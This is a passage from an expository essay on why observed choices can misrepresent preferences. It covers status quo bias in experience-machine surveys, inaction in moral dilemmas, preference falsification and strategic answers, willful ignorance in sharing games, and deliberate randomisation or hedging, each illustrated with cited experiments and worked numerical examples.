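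We can't attribute the whole difference to the status quo, because Weijers changed the story in several ways. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) separates the effects of these changes. Removing distractions from Nozick's story raised support for the machine by 16 percentage points, asking about a stranger raised it by another 12, and dividing the stranger's past life between the machine and reality raised it by 12 more. Only the last change targeted the status quo alone, though choosing for someone else may also make people less attached to the life they have.

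In 2011 Basil Smith objected that De Brigard's samples were too small and that the published account left out important details of the procedure. He also argued that students who left the machine would lose the people they took to be their friends and family. Refusing to leave would then show attachment to those people rather than to the status quo itself. Smith also doubted that anyone filling in a questionnaire could think like someone who really faced the choice.

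Weijers tested the point about relationships. Of 140 Americans surveyed online, 42 per cent thought they should enter a machine that would give them a more enjoyable life. In a second survey of 101 people, the scenario specified that all their friends and family had already entered machines, so they would lose contact with them either way. The share rose to 68 per cent. Much of what looks like a preference for reality, or for the status quo, therefore seems to be loyalty to particular people. An ordinary preference ranking can include that loyalty, so explaining it doesn't require κ.

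Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that De Brigard's questions only shift status quo bias from favouring reality to favouring the machine. This is a good reason not to rely on the reversed question alone, but it's no objection to comparing answers to the original and reversed questions. Rowland also points out that a person can value reality and still choose the machine if it is pleasant enough. De Brigard's results fit this view, since 87 per cent chose to stay in the machine when the alternative was prison, but only 50 per cent did when the alternative was wealth in Monaco.

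To test whether reality matters at all, Rowland told 81 people that Boris would be equally happy in the machine and in reality. More than 90 per cent said he should choose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the survey's lack of an "equally good" option a serious mistake. But Rowland asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference, so the missing option probably had little effect.

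Weijers has raised a more serious difficulty, the "freebie problem", which Geist (2024), in *Is The Experience Machine Fatal to a Utilitarian Conception of Justice?*, sets out with some simple algebra. Let x be the value of Boris's experiences, which is the same in both lives. Let y be the extra value of living in reality if reality matters, and let p be the probability that it doesn't. The expected value of the machine is x, and the expected value of the real life is

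x + (1 − p)y

This is larger than x unless p is exactly 1. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that reality is worthless should still choose it, because they give up no pleasure by doing so. Rowland's result therefore shows that few people are certain reality is worthless, but it gives little indication of how much pleasure they would give up for it. However, most participants said they chose reality because it matters in itself, which suggests they were not just playing safe.

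In the chapter *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) again attributes the reluctance to enter the machine to psychological influences, adding risk aversion to status quo bias. The chapter also points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where people find meaning in simulated experiences. The experiments don't fully support the title. Slightly more than half of the students who knew nothing about their real life would have left the machine for it, and three of 24 would have left it for prison. Refusals to leave don't show that reality has no value for people, though Nozick was too quick to infer its value from refusals to enter.

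### Refusing to act in moral dilemmas

A similar problem affects research on moral judgement. In a well-known dilemma, a runaway tram will kill five people unless you push a man in front of it. Someone who refuses to push him may be following a rule against killing, or may be reluctant to do anything at all. Gawronski and colleagues (2017), in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*, developed a model that separates these explanations. They called it the CNI model, after its three quantities:

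- C is the probability that a person's answer follows the consequences.
- N is the probability that it follows the moral norm, if it does not follow the consequences.
- I is the probability that the person chooses to do nothing, if neither the consequences nor the norm decides the answer.

To estimate them, the researchers vary both the norm and the consequences. The tram dilemma could have four versions. In two, you could push the man, either to save five people or merely to save a parked car. In the other two, someone else is about to push him for one of those reasons, and you could stop them. The norm against killing favours acting in these last two versions, so a person who wants to follow it has to intervene.

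With invented results, the method works like this:

| Possible action | Norm favours | Consequences favour | Probability of acting | Share who act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push him to save five people | Inaction | Action | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 60% |
| Push him to save a car | Inaction | Inaction | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 10% |
| Stop someone pushing him to save a car | Action | Action | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 80% |
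| Stop someone pushing him to save five people | Action | Inaction | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 30% |

The first two versions differ only in their consequences, so C is 60 minus 10 per cent, or 0.5. The second and fourth differ by (1 − C)N, which is 20 per cent, so N is 0.4. That leaves 30 per cent of people whose answers follow neither consequences nor norms. They include the 10 per cent who act in the second version, so the other 20 per cent must do nothing, and I is 20 divided by 30, or about 0.67. These people have a general preference for inaction.

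The model can also be tested, because it uses three quantities to fit four results. If it is right, the consequences should make the same difference whether the norm favours action or inaction. Here they do, since 80 minus 30 is also 50. An observer who saw only the first version would know that 40 per cent of people refused to push the man, but not how many refused because of the norm.

Gawronski and colleagues used the model in eight studies of how moral judgements vary with gender, mental distraction, the wording of the question and psychopathy. They concluded that psychologists needed to reconsider some leading theories about these judgements. For example, a group that more often refuses to push the man may only be more reluctant to act, rather than more concerned about moral norms.

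Baron and Goodwin (2021), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, criticise the model because its estimate of I comes from answers that seem perverse. It is hard to see why anyone would do nothing when the norm and the consequences both favour acting, or act when both favour inaction. In the invented results, 20 per cent of people would let someone push a man under a tram to save a car, and 10 per cent would push him themselves.

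Baron and Goodwin suggest that many such answers come from ambiguous stories, in which people disagree about which norm applies or which outcome is worse. Suppose half of the people who failed to stop the push thought they would be dragged under the tram too. Without them, perverse answers would be at 10 per cent on each side, and the general preference for inaction would disappear. Ambiguity also affects comparisons between groups. People with psychopathic traits may read an ambiguous story differently, and a researcher could mistake this for a difference in how much they care about norms or consequences.

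Gawronski and colleagues had already replied to an earlier version of this criticism. They said that Baron and Goodwin misunderstood key parts of the model and confused effects on behaviour with the mental processes that explain it. The distinction is fair, because I can describe a pattern of answers without saying what causes it, just as κ describes Ana's refusals without explaining them. But a researcher who calls the pattern a preference for inaction is making a claim about its cause. The researcher could support that claim by asking people what they thought would happen in each version and checking whether those who understood the story as intended still chose to do nothing.

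## Lying and choosing for an audience

Asking people what they were thinking only helps if they answer honestly. Ana may have praised the sea because her manager comes from the coast. A person is insincere when she says or does something to influence what other people believe or do, so it might not match her own ranking of the options.

Choices can be insincere too. Suppose Ana accepts a transfer to the coast that she doesn't want, because refusing would make her look unambitious to her boss. An observer who trusts behaviour over talk will conclude that she prefers the coast. Her choice does show that she would rather move and look ambitious than stay inland and look unambitious. But it doesn't show where she would choose to live if her boss would never find out about the choice.

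### Answers shaped for the listener

Some people adjust their answers to look good, for example by claiming to vote more often than they do. Others adjust them to influence a decision. Suppose a council asks residents what a new park would be worth to them, and one resident values it at $50. If she expects the park to be free, she does best to say $500, because a high answer costs her nothing and makes the park more likely. If she expects the council to charge each resident whatever they said, she does best to say $5 and hope that her neighbours' answers get it built. To work out her true value from her answer, an observer has to know how she thought the council would use it.

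The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. In Kuran's account, a person speaking in public weighs what she will get from the group's decision, how others will treat her, and the satisfaction of speaking her mind. One voice rarely changes the decision, so what she says usually depends on the other two.

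In 1991 Kuran used this idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. In a simple version, ten people each have a threshold, the percentage of the population that must openly oppose the government before they will too. The thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. Only the first person protests, because 10 per cent is not enough for anyone else. If the second person's threshold falls from 20 to 10, she joins in, which brings in the third, then the fourth, until nine of the ten are protesting. An observer counting protesters just before the change would have seen only one opponent. Because nobody can see the thresholds, the theory explains such surprises better than it predicts them.

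### Hiding an answer in a list

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive attitude without asking anyone to say whether they hold it. A researcher shows half of a random sample four harmless statements and asks how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same four statements plus a sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 30 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement.

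This method works only if people count honestly and the extra statement doesn't change how they count the others. Someone who agrees with all five statements reveals that she agrees with the extra one, so researchers try to choose harmless statements that few people will accept or reject in full. The method is also imprecise. With 500 people in each half and a typical spread of answers, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 18 to 42 per cent when the estimate is 30. It also gives a figure only for the group, so the observer learns nothing about any one member.

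Timothy Frye and colleagues used lists of politicians to estimate support for Vladimir Putin in early 2015. More than 85 per cent of Russians expressed support when asked directly, while the list estimate was about 80 per cent. Falsification therefore seemed to account for little of his popularity at the time. The researchers warned that even this gap might come from the method, because people may undercount when a list gets longer.

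### Saying what one would pay

Hypothetical bias is the difference between people's answers when nothing is at stake and their choices when the consequences are real. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, cites meta-analyses of surveys about public goods in which people overstated what they would pay by 35 to 200 per cent. At those rates, people who say they would pay $100 on average would actually pay between $33 and $74. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 87 valuation studies, reports that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of two. For consumer goods, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019) found a smaller gap of about 21 per cent across 77 studies, with a larger gap for more valuable products.

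We shouldn't treat the whole gap as lying. A respondent may forget her other expenses, or intend to pay and then fail to.

Some recent studies have found no significant average gap between hypothetical and real choices, and a few researchers have cited this as a reason to stop paying participants. Fitzgerald replies that most modern experiments measure the effect of a change, and that the average gap doesn't show whether hypothetical questions distort that effect. Suppose people would really pay $4 for a jar of honey and $4.50 if it had a sustainability label, but in a survey they say $4 and $6. A researcher who tested only the plain jar would find no bias, even though the survey exaggerates the value of the label fourfold. In data from three experiments, Fitzgerald found that the bias in the average and the bias in the effect often differed and sometimes had opposite signs.

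One popular remedy, which researchers call "cheap talk", is to warn people about the problem before they answer. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga (2025), in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, examined twelve articles that tested such warnings and published their wording. Only three found that the warning worked, and four had mixed results. A warning may make people more careful, but it gives a respondent who wants the park built no reason to stop exaggerating.

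A better remedy for strategic answers is to change what the answer can affect. Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) describe the usual conditions for a truthful yes or no. The survey must be able to influence the decision, and payment must be compulsory for everyone if the plan goes ahead. If a resident's vote can only affect whether the council builds the park at $40 per resident, she should say yes exactly when the park is worth at least $40 to her. Asking her again at a different price can spoil this, because she may start to think the price is negotiable.

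### Paying to leave a sharing game

In the dictator game, one person divides some money between herself and a stranger, who has to accept the split. Many people give something, which may suggest that they care about the stranger. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, tested this inference by letting people leave the game.

In the first study, 40 students each decided how to divide $10 with an anonymous student in the same room. The researchers then offered each of the 40 a chance to take $9 and leave, before the recipients had heard anything about the game. If a student accepted, the recipient would get nothing and never learn that there had been anything to share. Otherwise the division would go ahead, and the recipient would read the instructions.

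Nobody who cares only about the money should take the $9. A selfish person can keep all $10, and a generous one can keep $9 and give away $1. Yet 11 of the 40 took it. The second study repeated the game and added a private version, in which recipients got any gift as an unexplained addition to their pay for another task:

| | Planned to give something | Took the $9 |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
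| Second study, recipient would know about the game | 16 of 21 | 9 of 21 |
| Second study, recipient would never know | 13 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

The private version rules out several other explanations. If people had left to avoid responsibility, or because they thought the experimenters wanted them to, they would have left the private game too. Apparently they paid a dollar so that nobody would expect anything of them. Hashimoto, Mifune and Yamagishi later replicated the original result in Japan (*To Be Perceived as Altruistic*).

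Dana and colleagues express the motive as a formula:

U = X − m − a|e − m|

X is the money to be divided, m is the gift, e is what the giver thinks the recipient expects, and a is how much the giver minds departing from that expectation. Suppose X is $10 and e is $5. Giving $5 has a utility of 5, and keeping everything has a utility of 10 − 5a. If she leaves, the recipient expects nothing, so she gets 9. She gives $5 if a is above 1 and she has no exit, but if she can leave, she does so whenever a is above 0.2.

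If expectations were the only motive, everyone who would have given $5 should have taken the $9 and left. Across the two ordinary games, 17 of the 43 people who had planned to give something left, but the other 26 stayed and gave. More than half of the people in the private game also planned a gift, though they may have wanted to look generous to the experimenters. The experiment shows that a gift is weak evidence of concern for the recipient, but many givers may still care. An observer can learn more by checking whether someone still gives when she could quietly avoid being asked.

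### Choosing not to know

In another experiment, Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang let people avoid finding out whether they were being selfish. Each person chose between $6 and $5 for herself. In the ordinary version, she knew that taking $6 would leave a stranger with $1, while taking $5 would give the stranger $5. Most people took the $5. In the other version, the stranger's payments were hidden, and there was an even chance that the $6 option was better for both of them. She could click a button to see the stranger's payments for free.

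Grossman and Hua (2025) report in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* that 44 per cent of the participants chose without looking. In 14 published studies that used the game, 1,492 of 3,332 people did the same, and the share ranged from 16 to 73 per cent. *Ignorance by Choice*, a meta-analysis of a wider set of experiments, found that 40 per cent chose without looking. Vu, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that the option of staying ignorant reduced generous choices from 55 to 39 per cent.

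Some of these people may not have bothered to click. In the original game, people who did nothing stayed ignorant, so the result could partly reflect a preference for the status quo. Grossman and Hua describe an experiment in which ignorance fell sharply when people had to choose actively whether to look, and fell further when they would see the payments unless they declined. But inattention alone would not explain why people readily click when the information can't oblige them to be generous.

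Vu's figures also suggest that many people wanted an excuse not to be generous. About 55 per cent of those who had the information from the start were generous. The share was about 7 percentage points higher, or 62 per cent, among those who chose to look. If 60 per cent of people look, those who look and are generous make up about 37 per cent of everyone. For 55 per cent to be generous when everyone knows, the other 18 per cent must come from the 40 per cent who prefer not to look, so nearly half of that group would have been generous if they had known. This is a rough calculation, because the figures come from different comparisons across many studies.

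People also behave more selfishly when they can share the blame. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes a version in which Alice and Bob each choose between the fair and the selfish division, and Cindy loses out only if both choose the selfish one. Each is much more likely to choose the selfish division than when deciding alone. The post concludes too quickly that true preferences appear only when nobody can single out an individual for condemnation. A selfish choice by Alice is also less likely to hurt Cindy when Bob can prevent the harm, so Alice may choose differently even if she cares about Cindy and not at all about blame.

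The audience in the ignorance game is also unclear. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result with a double-blind procedure designed to keep choices secret even from the experimenters. People who still avoid the information may be trying to keep a good opinion of themselves. That isn't insincere in the sense of trying to influence others, and an observer can't remove the motive by promising secrecy.

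### Misreporting when the truth works best

People sometimes misreport their preferences even when honesty is their best strategy. Most new doctors in the United States get their first hospital post through a central match, in which doctors and hospital programmes rank each other. A computer sends each doctor's application to her first choice. Each programme holds the applicants it likes best and rejects the rest, whose applications then go to their next choice. A programme can later drop an applicant it is holding for one it prefers.

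Suppose a doctor likes programme A best but is tempted to rank B first because she thinks she has little chance at A. Ranking B first can't help her and could lose her a place at A. If she ranks A first and A rejects her, B will consider her exactly as it would have if she had ranked B first.

Alex Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek gave a similar ranking task, with money at stake, to 1,714 medical students who had just been through the match. About 23 per cent misreported their preferences. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer studied the Israeli match for graduate psychology programmes, where applicants could rank the same programme with and without a scholarship. Of those who ranked such a programme, about 19 per cent ranked it higher without a scholarship than with one, or listed it only without one.

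Many of these psychologists probably feared that asking for money would hurt their chances, and an observer who trusted their lists would mistake that fear for a dislike of scholarships. In other systems such fears are justified. Under the rules Boston used to assign school places until 2005, a popular school could fill up with children who had ranked it first, so a family whose first choice was a school their child was unlikely to get into might lose its second choice too. To interpret a ranking, the observer needs to know both the rules and what the person believed about them.

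### Choosing in front of an algorithm

Streaming services and social media sites infer what people like from what they play and skip, and many users know this. Suppose a user would get 1 unit of utility from a cat video, but expects that watching it will lead the site to replace ten later videos with cat videos, each of which she likes 0.2 units less. She would gain 1 unit now and lose 2 later, so she skips it, and the site infers that she doesn't like cat videos.

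Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, looked for this behaviour with a music player they built. They analysed data from 657 of their 750 recruits. Everyone heard randomly chosen songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, and the second 6.4.

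These participants may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. A second comparison is harder to explain that way. At the start, the researchers told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half only that the study was about the public's taste in music. Those expecting recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes on average and moved through songs faster. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to teach the algorithm what they wanted.

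About 47 per cent of participants also described doing this on their own accounts. ChatGPT classified their answers, and its results varied a good deal between runs. One participant had liked a Blink-182 song they hated in order to hear more punk. Others browsed privately or kept several accounts. One person interviewed for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) talked loudly about certain topics so that an app would overhear.

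Users may also act on behalf of other people. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025) surveyed 100 users for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, and 32 had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what others saw. They show mathematically that this can help. When an algorithm has too little data on a minority's tastes, it recommends popular items to everyone. If enough mainstream users pretend to like a niche item, the algorithm can start recommending it to the people who really want it. The minority then gets more accurate recommendations, although the data is less accurate about the users who pretended.

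Behaviour with a temporary cause is not always misleading either. In a field experiment reported in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a platform ran a short campaign to promote social good. Its algorithm learned from what users did during the campaign, and users remained more engaged after the campaign ended. The campaign may have led some of them to content they liked but would not otherwise have found.

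### Making honesty pay

The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, published in 1964, rewards people for stating what something is worth to them. Suppose Nadia's concert ticket is worth $250 to her. She writes down the lowest price she would accept, and a computer then draws a price between $0 and $500, with every price equally likely. She sells at the drawn price if it is at least as high as hers, and otherwise keeps the ticket.

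In an ordinary sale, Nadia might ask for $300 in the hope of getting more. Here her figure affects only whether she sells, not the price she receives. If she writes $300 and the computer draws $280, she misses a sale that would have left her $30 better off. If she writes $200 and it draws $220, she sells for $30 less than the ticket is worth to her. Writing $250 avoids both mistakes. Bursztyn and colleagues used the same principle when they asked students how much money they would need to give up TikTok.

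But the penalty for a wrong answer is small. If Nadia writes $300, the price has a one in ten chance of falling between $250 and $300, in which case she misses an average gain of $25. Her mistake therefore costs her $2.50 on average. A mistake of $10 would cost her an average of 10 cents. She may not think it worth the effort to work out her exact value.

She may also misunderstand the rules and bargain out of habit. Timothy Cason and Charles Plott tested this in 2014 by giving people a card that the experimenters would buy back for exactly $2, so they knew what it was worth to everyone. They then used the procedure to ask for the lowest price each person would accept, and only about 17 per cent got it right the first time. A researcher using a mug instead of the card could have mistaken this confusion for unusual preferences.

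The procedure also requires something the researcher can deliver, which rules out most questions about wetlands and governments. And it doesn't stop people from answering to impress an audience. If Nadia wants the researchers to think she is devoted to the band, she can write $400, which at these odds will cost her only $22.50 on average. Real money gives her a reason to be honest about what the ticket is worth to her, but her wish to impress the researchers may be stronger.

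### Lies as evidence of values

Stuart Armstrong, who studies how software could learn human values, suggested using lies to find out what people value. In *Using lying to detect human values*, Armstrong starts from the observation that we can often see when someone is claiming a value they don't have. They hesitate or grimace, for instance. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People carry a model of their own values, and that model is what we mean by their values.
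2. Because of this model, a person's own values feel to her like facts.
3. Lying about values therefore produces the same signs as lying about facts.
4. So we could train software to detect lies about facts, where we can check the truth, and then use it on what people say about their values.

Armstrong presents the resemblance between the two kinds of lie as an assumption. Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023) came close to testing it in *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*. They trained two sizes of a small language model on true and false written statements about people's memories, weekend plans, and opinions on subjects such as abortion. Models trained and tested on opinions classified 81 to 83 per cent of statements correctly. Models trained only on memories and plans classified 49 to 53 per cent of opinions correctly, about the same as guessing.

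Loconte and colleagues' analysis of the wording suggests why. Descriptions of true memories contained more concrete words than descriptions of false ones, but honest statements of opinion contained fewer than dishonest ones. People who honestly described their view of abortion tended to reason about it, while those who invented a view described it in more concrete terms. A detector trained to treat concrete wording as a sign of truth would therefore rate invented opinions as more truthful than honest ones.

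This is good evidence against the assumption for written statements, but Armstrong also had faces and voices in mind. The participants were lying on instruction and had little to lose. A larger model might detect signs that these two missed, though the bigger of the two was no better at applying what it had learned to opinions. Even detectors of a single kind of lie can be unreliable. Kleinberg, van der Toolen and colleagues (2018), in *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions*, built one for false weekend plans that was right more than 80 per cent of the time at first, but only 63 per cent with a new group.

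A different problem, raised by a commenter on Armstrong's post, is that many people who claim a value they don't act on, such as a love of animals, sincerely believe they have it. They aren't lying, so a perfect lie detector would pass them. Armstrong could reply that their self-model defines their values, but then the detector shows what people believe they value, and whether that is their true preference is still disputed.

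An observer who already knows that a statement is a lie can still learn about the speaker's values from it. If Ana praises the sea only to please her manager, her remark doesn't show whether she likes the sea, but it does show that she wants her manager's approval. The students who left the sharing game showed a similar desire, and they paid a dollar to satisfy it.

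## Hedging and undecided preferences

Ana may praise the sea sincerely and still mislead an observer, because she may not know what she wants. People who are unsure what they want, or what will happen, often hedge, which means they choose something that would turn out tolerably well across several possibilities. Someone who packs both a raincoat and sunglasses is hedging about the weather.

People can also hedge about their own tastes. Omar, a fourth invented person, has won a weekend away and can't tell whether he would enjoy hiking or a city more, so he picks a small town with woods nearby. He would switch to hiking or the city as soon as he was sure which he preferred. An observer might mistake his hedge for a moderate preference, but someone who liked small towns best would still choose one however well he knew himself. Omar's choice isn't a random error, since he would defend it if asked,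 and he isn't delaying, since he has already chosen.

### Two readings of the same answers

Suppose a researcher offers Omar only the hiking weekend and the city weekend, and asks him ten times which he wants. Omar knows that one of his ten answers will be drawn at random and that he will get the weekend he picked. He picks hiking six times.

If his answers vary because of error, the formula for noisy choices gives the difference in utility between the two weekends. With a choice precision, θ, of 1, it is

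u_hiking − u_city = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

so Omar seems to have a mild preference for hiking.

Now suppose he is hedging. He thinks he is either an outdoor person or a city person, and he judges each plan by how it would turn out in the worse case:

| | If he is an outdoor person | If he is a city person | Worse case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiking for certain | $300 | $100 | $100 |
| City for certain | $200 | $500 | $200 |
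| 60% chance of hiking, 40% of the city | $260 | $260 | $260 |

If Omar picks hiking six times and the city four times, his plan is worth $260 on average whichever kind of person he is. No other split has a better worst case. On this reading, the figure of 0.41 doesn't measure anything. It even wrongly implies that he prefers hiking, because he would take the city if he had to take one weekend for certain. *Deliberately Stochastic* (2018) develops a general theory of this kind, in which people vary their answers to get the mixture they like best.

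### Giving different answers on purpose

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested whether people do this. They asked 80 students to choose between two lotteries at a time. In one pair, one lottery paid $0.50 or $4.50 with equal chances, and the other paid between $1.60 and $2.80. The students answered each question several times, and the researchers paid them for one of these answers, drawn at random.

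In the first part, other questions came between the repetitions, and nobody told the students that questions would recur. In a later part, they saw the same question three times in a row and knew that they would. Someone whose tastes change with her mood might answer differently after ten minutes, but she has little reason to do so within seconds. These are the shares of students who changed their answer to at least one question:

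| Type of question | Repetitions far apart | Repetitions in a row |
|---|---|---|
| One lottery always at least as good | 6% | 0% |
| One lottery clearly better | 3% | 6% |
| Neither clearly better | 90% | 70% |
| Any question | 90% | 71% |

When a hard question came three times in a row, students took a median of seven seconds to answer it the first time and two seconds after that, so they were probably not thinking it through again. On some questions they could pay 5 cents to have a computer toss a coin for them, and 29 per cent did so at least once. The researchers later asked the students why they had given different answers in a row. Two coders classified the replies and agreed on those of 52 students who had varied their answers, 41 of whom said they had done it deliberately. Most of those who varied their answers on purpose mentioned spreading their bets or balancing a risky option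 with a safe one.

Smaller experiments gave similar results. Half of 26 students varied their answers when the stakes were ten times higher. So did 34 per cent of 47 students choosing between payment dates, and 42 per cent of 57 students dividing money between themselves and others.

People also do this in important decisions. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, describe a German admissions system in which students submitted several rankings of universities at once, and only one, drawn at random, counted. About 14 per cent of students submitted conflicting rankings, although they had no strategic reason to.

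Indifference can't easily explain all of this. In *Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2023), people could choose their own odds of getting each option. When one option was an even chance of $20 or nothing, on average they wanted to mix it with every sure amount from about $5.30 to $12. Someone who was merely indifferent would have wanted to mix them only near a single amount.

### Do people want the mixture?

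Other researchers think that noise explains most of the variation. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, point out that the hard questions in the original experiment also had the lotteries that were closest in value. Their average payouts differed by at most 36 cents, compared with at least 75 cents in the easy questions. Anyone who chooses noisily will be least consistent when the options are close in value.

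In their first experiment, 103 people answered 37 questions four times each, with other questions in between, and then chose their own odds for the same pairs. In 945 cases a person asked for a real mixture, but only 15 per cent of these mixtures matched the proportions in that person's earlier answers. In 61 per cent of these cases, the person had given the same answer all four times. This is good evidence that people don't vary their answers to carry out a plan to mix, though such a plan would be hard to follow across so many questions.

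Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people randomise on purpose when offered the option. In their third experiment, participants paid for a coin toss only 4.5 per cent of the time when they could, but 56 of the 221 (25 per cent) did so at least once, which is close to the original 29 per cent.

In *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024) let people either pay a small fee to pick an option themselves or have a computer pick at random for free. Most let the computer pick at least some of the time. This is weaker evidence of hedging than paying to randomize would be, because someone who was nearly indifferent would also let the computer pick to save the fee.

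A better test is to offer people their own mixture. Suppose Omar asks for a 60 per cent chance of hiking and a 40 per cent chance of the city. The researcher then lets him mix again, this time between hiking and his first mixture. If he wanted that mixture, he should take it unchanged. If the 60 per cent only reflected a noisy leaning towards hiking, he should lean towards hiking again, which would raise his chance of hiking above 80 per cent. *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026) reports the results of running this test online with 900 people. About 75 per cent of the observations fitted a noisy leaning, and fewer than 15 per cent fitted a real wish for the mixture, a smaller share than random answers would have produced.

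When someone's answers vary over a long series of questions, noise is the better first guess. Hedging is more plausible for Omar, who knew that the question would recur and that only one answer would count. But before deciding what the 60 per cent means, the researcher should offer him a lottery that gives each option as often as he chose it.

### Paying to keep options open

People can also hedge by keeping several options available and choosing later. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices between menus from which a person will later pick one item. If she knows what she will want, a menu is worth only as much as its best item, so she gains nothing from having a second item on it. If she strictly prefers a menu of two items to either item alone, she is choosing as if she were uncertain about her future tastes.

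Suppose Ana accepts the transfer to the coast, and the firm offers to sell her the right to move back after a year. She thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she will prefer the coast by $1,000 and a 30 per cent chance that she will prefer the inland city by the same amount. The right to return is then worth 0.3 × $1,000, or $300, to her. If she were certain that she would prefer the coast, the right would be worth nothing to her.

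An observer who sees her pay $300 learns that she has doubts about staying on the coast, provided she isn't buying the right for some other reason, such as a parent who may fall ill. But the price doesn't show how strong the doubts are. A 10 per cent chance of liking the inland city better by $3,000 would justify the same payment. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (Sadowski, 2013) notes that standard models can't separate a person's possible tastes from her beliefs about which she will have. Sadowski separates them by looking at how the person's choices between menus depend on events that an observer can see.

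Ana may be assuming the worst about her future tastes rather than weighing probabilities. Gorno and Natenzon show in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility* that this kind of behaviour also fits someone who is extremely pessimistic in this way. If Ana assumed the worst, she would pay up to $1,000 for the right to return, however unlikely she was to use it.

### Refusing a trade in both directions

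A similar pessimism can make people refuse to trade. In *Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2024), a person has several plausible ways to value things. She works out what an option is worth in money under each of them and goes by the lowest figure:

V(p) = min c(p, v), over all v in W

Here W is the set of utility functions she finds plausible, and c(p, v) is the sum of money that is exactly as good as option p according to v.

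Suppose a person thinks a mug might be worth $1 or $2 to her. If she buys it, the worst case is that it is worth only $1, so she will pay no more than that. If she sells it, the worst case is that she gives up something worth $2, so she will accept no less. Her selling price is twice her buying price, even though she gives gains and losses equal weight.

The same reasoning applies to swaps. Suppose she thinks that either the mug is worth $2 and a chocolate bar $1, or the other way round:

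| | Mug $2, chocolate $1 | Mug $1, chocolate $2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the mug for the chocolate | −$1 | +$1 | −$1 |
| Swap the chocolate for the mug | +$1 | −$1 | −$1 |

She refuses both swaps, as most of Knetsch's students did, though she isn't attached to either object. If she started with nothing, she would value each object at $1 but a coin toss between them at $1.50, so she would rather toss the coin than choose.

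Ana may have refused both transfers for this reason. Moving to the coast would have been a mistake on one view of her tastes, and moving back would have been a mistake on another. An observer who fitted a status quo weight, κ, to her refusals would get a positive number, even though living in her current home would not have made her like it better.

### Telling caution from attachment

If people refuse to trade because they are unsure what things are worth to them, they should trade more readily when they are more certain. Attachment to what they already have would not obviously have this effect. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues cite a review of 45 studies in which the gap between selling and buying prices was largest for public goods, smaller for ordinary goods and smallest for various forms of money. They also cite experiments by Ray Weaver and Shane Frederick in which the gap shrank sharply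 when people learned a market price between the usual buying and selling prices, and grew when the market price they learned was very high or very low.

These results fit caution well, but Weaver and Frederick explained theirs differently. They thought people dislike getting a bad deal, and so refuse to pay more than the market price or sell for less.

Other evidence counts against loss aversion as the cause of the gap between selling and buying prices. If it were the cause, people with a large gap should also tend to turn down bets that give them equal chances of winning or losing the same sum. *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 4,000 American adults and found little connection between the two. But this doesn't rule out other kinds of attachment, such as valuing a thing because it already exists.

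The firm could send Ana abroad for a year, so that neither office is the status quo, and then let her choose one of the two offices or a coin toss between them. If she had refused the transfers only because she prefers to stay where she is, she should now choose the office she likes better over the coin toss. If she is cautious, she may prefer the toss to either office.

Tests of this kind are also a problem for the theory. Caution implies that people really want mixtures, which Adeney rarely found. It also implies that nobody dislikes mixing, but Agranov and Ortoleva mention early results in which people who liked to randomise over gains disliked it over losses. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues acknowledge that their theory can't explain why some people randomise between sure sums of money, and that researchers haven't yet tested it as thoroughly as its rivals.

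### Hedging across paid tasks

Hedging can also distort an experiment in which one person answers several questions. Suppose a researcher asks someone ten times whether she wants $4 or a coin toss for $10. She dislikes risk and would take the $4 if asked only once. But if the researcher pays for all ten answers, ten tosses will bring her $50 on average, and less than $40 only about one time in six. She therefore chooses the toss every time, and the researcher concludes that she doesn't mind risk.

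A similar example from Ohio State University involves risky stocks and a safe treasury bill. Goods that are used together cause the same problem. Someone may choose a left shoe over an apple only because she can choose the matching right shoe in the next question.

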